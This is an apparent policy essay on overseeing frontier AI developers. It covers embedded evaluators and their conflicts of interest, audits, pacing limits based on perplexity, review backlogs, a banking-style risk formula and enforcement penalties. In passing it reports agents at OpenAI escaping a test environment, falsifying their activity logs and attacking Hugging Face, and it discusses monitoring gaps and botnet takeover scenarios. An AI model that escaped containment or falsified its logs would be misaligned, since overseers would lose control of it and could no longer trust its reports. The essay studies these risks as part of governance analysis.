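METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models. METR used these mostly to analyse data. METR has also received access and tokens from other developers.

Under an arrangement with Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, 20 times the budget of the American government's testing centre.

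Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it would prefer money from a common pool or the government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Accenture does not seem to meet one of the letter's conditions, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

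Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's money more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing its main funder. The people doing the evaluations may still worry about their own part of the business. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more truthful after polluters stopped choosing and paying them, which suggests that such worries can affect what evaluators report.

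Evaluators who refuse cash can still have conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that METR could answer "No" for its Anthropic assessment even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the discussions, but the standard did not require the evaluator to step aside.

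Bak-Coleman identifies other gaps in AEF-1. It does not specifically ask about recent employment or past consulting, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. It also prohibits the company under assessment from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so.

The second gap could matter for Goodfire, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make models safer, but a supervisor should not count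 it as an independent check.

Some of these conflicts would be easy to reduce. A standard could require evaluators who are discussing a job with a company to leave the assessment, and bar them from joining the company for a year afterwards. Evaluation organizations would lose some recruits under these rules, since few people have the right skills and many of those who do have worked for a developer or may want to.

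### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

The White House accord of 29 September extends the idea beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Its six signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators as part of the accord's four layers of checks, and they reportedly have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

The choice between auditors and evaluators gives companies a lot of discretion. A company could satisfy the pledge with an auditor who visits once, checks that it followed its safety framework, and never sees a training run. A company that missed the deadline would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible even though the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise.

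The accord's board-level oversight would work better if evaluators could reach the board without going through managers. The open letter asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with directors. If METR thought a company had crossed a warning threshold, directors would then hear about it while they could still ask management to slow down.

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits, which large frontier developers must have every year from 2028 under SB 315. A company that dislikes the results cannot end the audits, as it could under a voluntary arrangement. But a developer could start and finish a training run between two audits, and if Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, an annual audit could be out of date within months. If the company also chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement has the same problem as the audits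 in Gujarat.

Annual audits and embedded evaluators would therefore work better together. The evaluators could notice a problem as it arose, and the auditor could later check whether the company had dealt with it. Neither the accord nor SB 315 requires this combination.

### The case that this is not oversight

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, and that the bank cannot remove them.

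METR is also socially close to the people it assesses. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The accounting profession's rules would normally require an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit to withdraw, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

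Gyges also argues that METR's free tokens are worth money, possibly millions of dollars, even if METR would never sell them. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organisation METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof.

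The evaluation teams are also small relative to the company. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks provide about half a person-year of work. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, fifteen interviews would reach at most one in 200. Apollo's six people would provide two person-years over four months if they all worked full time, which is much more but still small compared with the work of a company that trains several models at once.

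The lack of legal power may be the most serious of these problems for a supervisor, though Gyges regards it as the least serious. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them. Bak-Coleman similarly points out that an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. This can influence how evaluators word their conclusions even if the company never makes a threat.

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' conditions for institutional control, embedding gives evaluators information, often early, but no authority. If METR had concluded in October that Anthropic had to pause, it could have told the company and published a warning with much of the evidence removed, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to pause.

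Former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions of OpenAI's agreements unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. Their objection deserves some weight because they know from working there which records and conversations matter. After the October dismissals and the dispute over what one researcher had told METR, employees may hesitate to speak openly to evaluators inside the company.

More access will not solve the scientific problem of how to evaluate these models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Accountants can check a company's figures against established rules, but evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely state their safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly prove or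 disprove. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the science.

### What evaluators and companies reply

Anthropic argues that outside evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, since it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors. It does not claim that they relieve it of responsibility. Besides METR and Accenture, it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and has begun talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would help with the shortage of staff, and they could disagree with one another publicly, as the open letter recommends.

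The companies have given up some control over what evaluators publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. If a company's redactions make a conclusion hard to believe, the evaluator can tell readers so.

METR's main defence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic is its published work. In May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In November it disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, and it stated the extent of the redactions at the top of its report. An organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic would probably not have done these things. But METR has not yet published a finding that would threaten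 to halt a major release, so these reports do not prove that it would be equally frank about one.

METR has also long denied being an auditor or providing meaningful oversight, and describes its purpose as informing the public. This answers part of Gyges's complaint about METR, but not the one about Amodei's comparison with banks. If evaluators are meant to inform the public, someone else has to be able to act on what they find.

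Cotra still considers outside evaluation valuable, and wants companies to publish more of the evidence about risk so that researchers can develop better standards. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluator that publishes its method can be useful even when its first result is uncertain, because others can try the method on the next model.

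The replies make a persuasive case that evaluators inside a company can learn things that outsiders can't. In less than three months, a small METR team found a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates that no outside test would have uncovered. The replies are much less persuasive about the evaluators' power, because a company can still end the arrangement and an evaluator who objects can only publish. Lawmakers could change this without replacing the evaluators. A law could require each large developer to keep at least two evaluators from an approved list, forbid it to dismiss one without the supervisor's consent, and give the supervisor the full text of every report before the company redacts it.

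## Supervising internal use and the pace of development

Embedded evaluators can watch a company use an unreleased model, but few legal duties apply at that stage. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that product rules mostly take effect at release, while a developer's own staff usually get the most capable version first. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but it largely doesn't cover tools that a company builds only for its own use.

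### Why a release rule starts too late

On 4 December Anthropic published capability scores for three models it had not released, dating from August, September and November. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rule triggered by release would not yet apply to any of the three, even though the oldest has existed for at least three months.

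A loss of control during internal use could also do some of the worst damage. An agent that writes code for an AI developer may be able to reach training systems, model weights and monitoring tools that customers cannot access. A rule that applies only to release could encourage more internal use. If selling a model triggers a 45-day test but using it internally does not, a company in a hurry has a reason to keep its best model for its own researchers.

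California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by imposing duties on internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a single training run (also reported by 凤凰网). Unless later training brings them over the threshold, they are not frontier models under California law, regardless of how the company uses them.

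Supervision could instead begin at the first substantial internal use. The developer would notify the supervisor before staff or agents began to rely on a new model, and again before giving the model a new kind of access. OpenAI already required an alignment evaluation before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra, so a check at this point is practical.

### How AI research shortens the time for checking

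In June, Amodei wrote that AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. By September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expects AI research done by AI to become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. SmarterX reports that OpenAI's internal target is for AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028.

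Suppose an independent review takes three months. If progress doubles in speed, the review still takes three months, but in that time the company advances as far as it used to in six. By the end, the company may already have built its next model with help from the one under review.

Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the problem of developers building models faster than anyone can check them from the better-known problem that researchers do not fully understand their models. Better science might solve the second problem, but developers choose their pace, and a supervisor could change it without waiting for a scientific advance.

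### What a supervisor would track

The share of research that AI does is an obvious first measure, but the share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor substitute for it because programming is only part of the work. Suppose programming takes up half of a research project and AI cuts that time to a tenth. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so research is only 1.8 times faster, although AI writes nearly all the code. Even if programming took no time at all, research would only double in speed. A fivefold increase would mean that AI had also taken over much of the other half, such as choosing and interpreting experiments.

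Supervisors should ask how long comparable projects take from start to finish. SmarterX reports that Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, so whether progress is 1.8 or 2.1 times as fast as before could determine whether extra precautions apply.

Permissions determine how much harm an agent could do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more access than that purpose needs and a date when it stops unless somebody renews it. A separate system would record what each agent did, because the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company selling control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough at best, but a frontier developer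 runs far more agents than most organisations and could easily lose track of some.

Monitoring coverage is the share of agents' work that a monitor reads. A company that monitors 99 per cent of 10 million runs a month leaves 100,000 unread. These may be routine data processing or cybersecurity tests like the ones OpenAI had left outside its monitoring system before the attack on Hugging Face. The developer should report coverage separately for each level of permission, along with how long people take to respond to an alert.

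A supervisor could track capability gains between releases by requiring the same tests every month on the developer's best internal model. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a proposed federal framework, warns that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). Repeating an imperfect test can still reveal a sudden jump in capability, though it cannot establish that a model scoring below some threshold is safe.

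### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed their petition, and on 12 September he proposed a three-step plan. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

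Amodei proposes giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have, without halting training. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left alignment researchers little to study. Current models do give researchers something to study, and an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger. The urgency comes from Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

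*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details needed work. President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and two days later called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The White House accord followed at the end of the month. Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and let companies police themselves.

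The plan's one clear result so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access. Limits on the speed of development have not followed. The companies could easily endorse such limits because nobody had asked them to accept a specific number. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained in November that Anthropic had not named a concrete metric. Without one, a supervisor cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise to slow down.

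### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI offered a metric on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from that month. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

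*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives the four correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼ has a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.83. On average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of ½ would have a perplexity of 2.

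Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He had already argued that confidence in monitoring should increasingly set the pace of development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. One reason he gave was that models are getting smarter without putting their reasoning into words.

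Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, calling for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would first have to prove that its safeguards worked. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, success in alignment research would not remove the need for limits.

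Perplexity has advantages as a measure. A developer can calculate it before the model learns to act as an assistant or an agent, so a supervisor would get an early warning. It also reflects improvements in efficiency that a compute threshold misses. thezvi quotes a METR researcher, speaking personally, who considers it much better than compute for that reason. Publishing the figures gives competitors useful information, so OpenAI gave up some competitive advantage by doing so.

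Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the figure by altering the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

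The first drawback is easy to see in four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means better prediction. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. thezvi notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. It then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text.

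Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2 bits each, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 bits each. The second model has a higher loss per token, but it predicts the passage better because its total loss is 480 bits, compared with 500 for the first. A supervisor could solve both problems by measuring bits per byte on a secret collection of recent text that no developer had trained on.

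Kaplan's objections show that perplexity should not be the only limit, but it could still serve as an early warning, and Kaplan does not claim otherwise. Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more directly but are much less settled than perplexity. A supervisor could run these harder tests when perplexity falls suddenly.

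### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two measurements for each new generation of model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

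Neither figure measures safety. A longer review is not necessarily a better one, and the point at which the two times are equal has no special significance. The important quantity is "review debt", the unresolved findings that a developer carries from one generation into the next. Each developer would therefore also publish a completion rule, stating what it must finish before its next important step. The rule might require certain evaluations, a review of recent incidents, and either an answer to each open question or an explicit decision to accept the uncertainty.

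The last option could make the rule worthless if managers accepted every uncertainty. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor check whether the company had met its conditions and publish any override. The supervisor would also keep both clocks, because a developer could otherwise start timing a training run late or call a new generation a minor update. It would record each stage of development separately to make a late start easier to spot.

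A company could publish its times now without anyone's permission, and Rosenbacke and colleagues regard them as governance information that reveals little about capabilities. That seems optimistic, because build times show competitors how fast a developer is working, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on that subject. A confidential report to a supervisor would keep the times from competitors, but other companies would then feel less pressure to do the same.

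### Working through a backlog

Suppose a new generation arrives every 60 days, starting on day 0, and one team needs 90 days to review each. Over 360 days the developer produces six generations and the team completes four reviews.

Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and a team needs 90 days to review each one, working on one at a time. The team finishes the first review on day 90. The second model arrives on day 60 but waits until day 90 for its review to start, so its result comes 120 days after it arrived. Each later model waits 30 days longer than the one before, and the fourth result comes 180 days after that model arrived, on day 360. By then the fifth and sixth models are still waiting and the seventh has just arrived. After two years the team is four reviews behind.

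| Arrangement | Generations in 360 days | Completed reviews | When a result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One team, 90-day reviews** | 6 | 4 | After 90 days at first, then later each time |
| **One team, 45-day reviews** | 6 | 6 | 15 days before the next generation |
| **Two teams, 90-day reviews** | 6 | 5, with the sixth under way | 30 days after the next generation |
| **One team, next model held until the review ends** | 4 | 4 | Just before the developer can use the next model |
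| **One team, next training run held until the review ends** | 3 | 2, with the third under way | 60 days before the next generation |

A second team eliminates the queue, but every result still arrives 30 days after the developer has started using a newer model. Adding staff therefore cannot guarantee timely results, but faster reviews can if they remain thorough. Halving the review time probably means giving much of the work to AI models, and the supervisor would then need to know how often those models miss something.

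A holding rule makes the developer wait for the review's result before going ahead. How much this slows the developer depends on which steps must wait. If the company may train the next model during the review but not use it, a new generation arrives every 90 days, compared with every 150 days if training must wait too. Delaying only use is enough when the danger comes from using the finished model, but not when agents could escape during training, as happened at OpenAI.

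AI-driven research makes it harder for reviews to keep up. If the time to build a generation fell to 30 days, twelve would arrive in 360 days and the single team would still review four. Three teams could review every generation, but by the time each review finished, two newer generations would already be in use and a third would arrive that day. The milder holding rule would still allow only one generation every 90 days, so it would hold the developer back more as research sped up. Companies would therefore have the most reason to resist the rule when the supervisor had the most reason to keep it.

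### An early-warning system drawn from banking

The other proposals mainly cover one developer at a time. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators added tools for dangers that build up across many banks, and Mehta adapts these to models that AI companies use internally. A government coordinator would receive reports from developers, contracted testers and independent researchers. It would pass each report to a group of experts with a prepared plan, such as isolating a network or withdrawing an agent's access. The coordinator could also notice patterns that no company could see alone, such as the same way of breaking safeguards working at two companies, or several companies crossing a danger threshold in the same period.

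The second part of the system decides how strict the precautions must be. Mehta estimates how far the damage from a misaligned model could spread by multiplying three numbers:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is effective training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many people and systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1 and compare the model with the most autonomous or widely used one in the industry. A fourth measure is the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with hours counting less if the testers lack independence or access. A fifth is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

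Mehta's example is an internal research agent with *C* = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, *A* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the supervisor uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the developer, so only 588 hours count towards the minimum of 1,000. The model's consistency score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company must isolate the model further, stop it writing to software that feeds production systems, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

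These thresholds are illustrative, but the method has two advantages. A company faces stricter rules if it is secretive, and the response is more precise than a complete halt because researchers can keep using the model for other work. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities rose quickly and relax when they did not.

The OpenAI incident shows that the formula works badly when the main uncertainty is whether a model will stay contained. The agents were supposed to be confined to a test environment, so an assessor would have given them a very low reach (*R*). With the same compute and the maximum autonomy of 1, a reach of 0.02 gives 6 × 10²⁴, far below the strictest tier. Mehta adds a small minimum value of *R* for highly capable models, but here it would have to be about 0.17 to make a difference. A supervisor could instead score such a model by the reach it would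 have if it escaped.

Measuring autonomy against the industry leader also means that a company's *A* falls if a rival releases a far more autonomous agent, even though the company's own model is as dangerous as before. Fixed definitions would prevent this, provided the supervisor updated them when new kinds of access appeared.

Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Auditors can check a bank's capital in its accounts, but AI capability doesn't appear in accounts. Investors and lenders also react continuously to a bank's risks. A central bank can lend in a crisis, but nothing comparable could rescue the public from a misaligned system that had already spread. The figures could therefore give false assurance, so Mehta wants a voluntary pilot with simulated emergencies before anyone relies on them. Starting with a pilot is right, especially as neither of the American agencies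 in the plan has a mandate to demand incident reports.

### Gaming, rivals and antitrust law

Companies will try to improve any figure that can be used to slow them down. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and regulators responded by setting a floor. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. Mehta would similarly make AI developers publish both their own figures and a standard calculation, so that others would notice if the gap between them widened.

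Gaming a measure matters less if the supervisor uses it only to decide when to ask questions than if the supervisor uses it to decide what to permit. If a low loss automatically allowed or prevented a release, a developer could gain a lot by adjusting its training mix. If it only brought evaluators in sooner, the developer would gain much less, and the evaluators might discover the adjustment. But questions alone will not slow development. At some point the supervisor has to pause a step, and it should base that decision on several measures and state its reasons.

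A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and still has large bills to pay. Anthropic's agreements for computing power over eleven months may be worth as much as $517 billion, according to an estimate by The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Developers do seem able to absorb short pauses. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, and by November it had GPT-6.2 Astra, with a much lower loss than GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence of how a company would fare after a year's delay, or under a rule that applied repeatedly to it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding limits take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign would not have to stop alone.

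Such an agreement might break antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Pachocki's proposal is somewhat safer legally because each company would adopt the limits individually, though a court might still ask whether the companies had reached an understanding. A limit set by the supervisor would be simpler than a special exemption from Congress, because companies that each obey a public rule do not need to agree with one another.

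### What delay costs

Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, some people will die because of a delay that turns out to have been unnecessary. Nobody can identify these people in advance, so they are easy to overlook when making decisions about safety.

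Delay may also weaken defences. OpenAI describes a limited "defenders window" in which frontier AI can help people repair security flaws before similar models become widely available. Suppose freely available models are nine months behind the frontier. If a supervisor holds back a new model for three months without giving security teams early access, defenders lose a third of their head start.

Limiting what a model may do is often the least disruptive precaution. Withdrawing an internal agent's access to production code causes a company some inconvenience, while stopping a training run can leave thousands of chips idle. A supervisor can usually start by requiring tighter permissions and monitoring, and delay the next model only if the review is unfinished or has found something serious. That approach fails if the model can get around its restrictions. If a developer cannot show that its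 monitoring works, pausing the training run may be the only precaution that does not depend on the model staying within those restrictions.

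## Ordering changes, delaying releases and imposing penalties

Most of the faults that a supervisor finds will not justify stopping a training run. Suppose officials learn that a developer's monitor never reads the work of 1 per cent of its internal agents. They could respond in any of eight ways, from mildest to strongest:

| Step | What the supervisor does | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
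| **Question** | Asks which agents the monitor misses, and why | A few days of staff time |
| **Warning** | Records the gap and explains what will follow if it stays open | Little, at first |
| **Required fix** | Orders full coverage by a set date | Engineering work |
| **Extra testing** | Sends evaluators to attack the monitor | Time, and possibly bad news |
| **Delay** | Holds the next release until coverage is complete | Revenue, and ground lost to rivals |
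| **Fine** | Charges the company for missing the date | The fine and some embarrassment |
| **Suspension** | Stops a model already in use, or a training run | Customers and idle chips |
| **Loss of licence** | Ends the company's right to train frontier models | Most of the business |

The order is only approximate, because a delay can cost a developer more than a fine. If a new model is worth $10 million a day to its developer, one day's delay costs ten times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

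Suspension also needs technical preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling could mean slowing a model or limiting how many people use it, which gives officials an option short of stopping it entirely. These controls do not work on model weights that a company has already published.

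### Why mild steps depend on strong ones

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion, which works best when companies know that harsher measures can follow. Suppose that closing the monitoring gap costs $20 million. If officials would fine the company at most $1 million, it saves money by ignoring them, even if the fine is certain. If they might suspend a model that earns $10 million a day for 90 days, the company could lose $900 million, and a 3 per cent chance of that loss makes the repair worthwhile. The company will estimate that chance from what officials have done before, whatever the statute permits.

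Credit Suisse had good reason to doubt that its supervisor would force it to change. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, could restrict a bank's business, demand extra capital, ban managers from the industry and withdraw a licence, but it could not impose fines. FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. These identified 382 points requiring action, 113 of them rated as high or critical risk. Since 2012, FINMA had also issued nine reprimands and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank.

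The scandals continued. In 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale to UBS.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame for Credit Suisse's collapse on the bank's own leaders. It also criticised FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, for failing to make full use of its powers and for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. FINMA had done a good deal, including ordering capital surcharges, but everyone knew that withdrawing the licence of a bank that size could have damaged the whole economy. After the collapse, FINMA asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that make named senior managers responsible for particular failures.

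An AI supervisor could end up in the same position. Once hospitals, banks and government departments depend on a developer's models, officials will hesitate to revoke its licence, and the developer will know this. Threats of narrower orders are more credible. For example, a supervisor could make a company return to its previous model, or forbid it to use a new model internally while customers keep the old one.

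### What officials can order today

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives officials a general power to hold back a dangerous model.

California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the November report that Governor Newsom commissioned. The report recommends giving the state the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised that from January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

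The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the broadest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can open a structured dialogue with a provider, then require the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these orders concern the European market, so they would not stop an American company from using the same model in its own offices in San Francisco.

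In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a false public claim about safety testing. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of this ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders can be severe. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photographs. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. These remedies are better suited to a company that has misled its customers than to a developer that has been candid about a dangerous model.

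Courts can order almost anything that the facts justify, but they usually act late. California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction and civil penalties. The state's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of the 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents counted as one, or $2.5 billion if a million Californians were misled and each counted as one. That range is too wide to help a company much in deciding how careful to be.

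### How large a fine must be

A fine deters a company if its expected cost is greater than what the company gains by breaking the rule. Where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, the condition is

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*p*

Suppose that skipping a required test allows an early release worth $50 million, and that the supervisor has a 25 per cent chance of finding out. To deter the developer, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. The RAISE Act's fine for a first violation is $1 million, which makes the expected cost $250,000, or 0.5 per cent of the gain. Better detection would not make this fine a deterrent, because a developer certain to be caught would still come out $49 million ahead.

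The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of three bills now before Congress, sets daily penalty amounts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | When it passes $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act** | $1 million per violation | Never, for a single violation |
| **FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties** | $1 million per violation per day | After 200 days |
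| **FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order** | $10 million per violation per day | After 20 days |
| **EU AI Act** | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | If turnover exceeds about $6.7 billion |

Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, the necessary fine would fall to $62.5 million. Halting the release would also reduce the necessary fine, but by less. Even if officials could take away the entire $50 million whenever they caught the company, it would still have a 75 per cent chance of keeping the money, so the fine would have to exceed $150 million.

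Lawmakers can also reduce the fine for companies that report their own violations, but they have to choose the discount carefully. Suppose a company gains $50 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $240 million if it gets caught and $40 million if it reports itself. Hiding the violation has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company will report it. But it will also break the rule in the first place, because the $40 million fine is less than its gain. If the fine for self-reporting were $55 million, the company would lose money by breaking the rule, and reporting a violation would still cost it less than hiding one.

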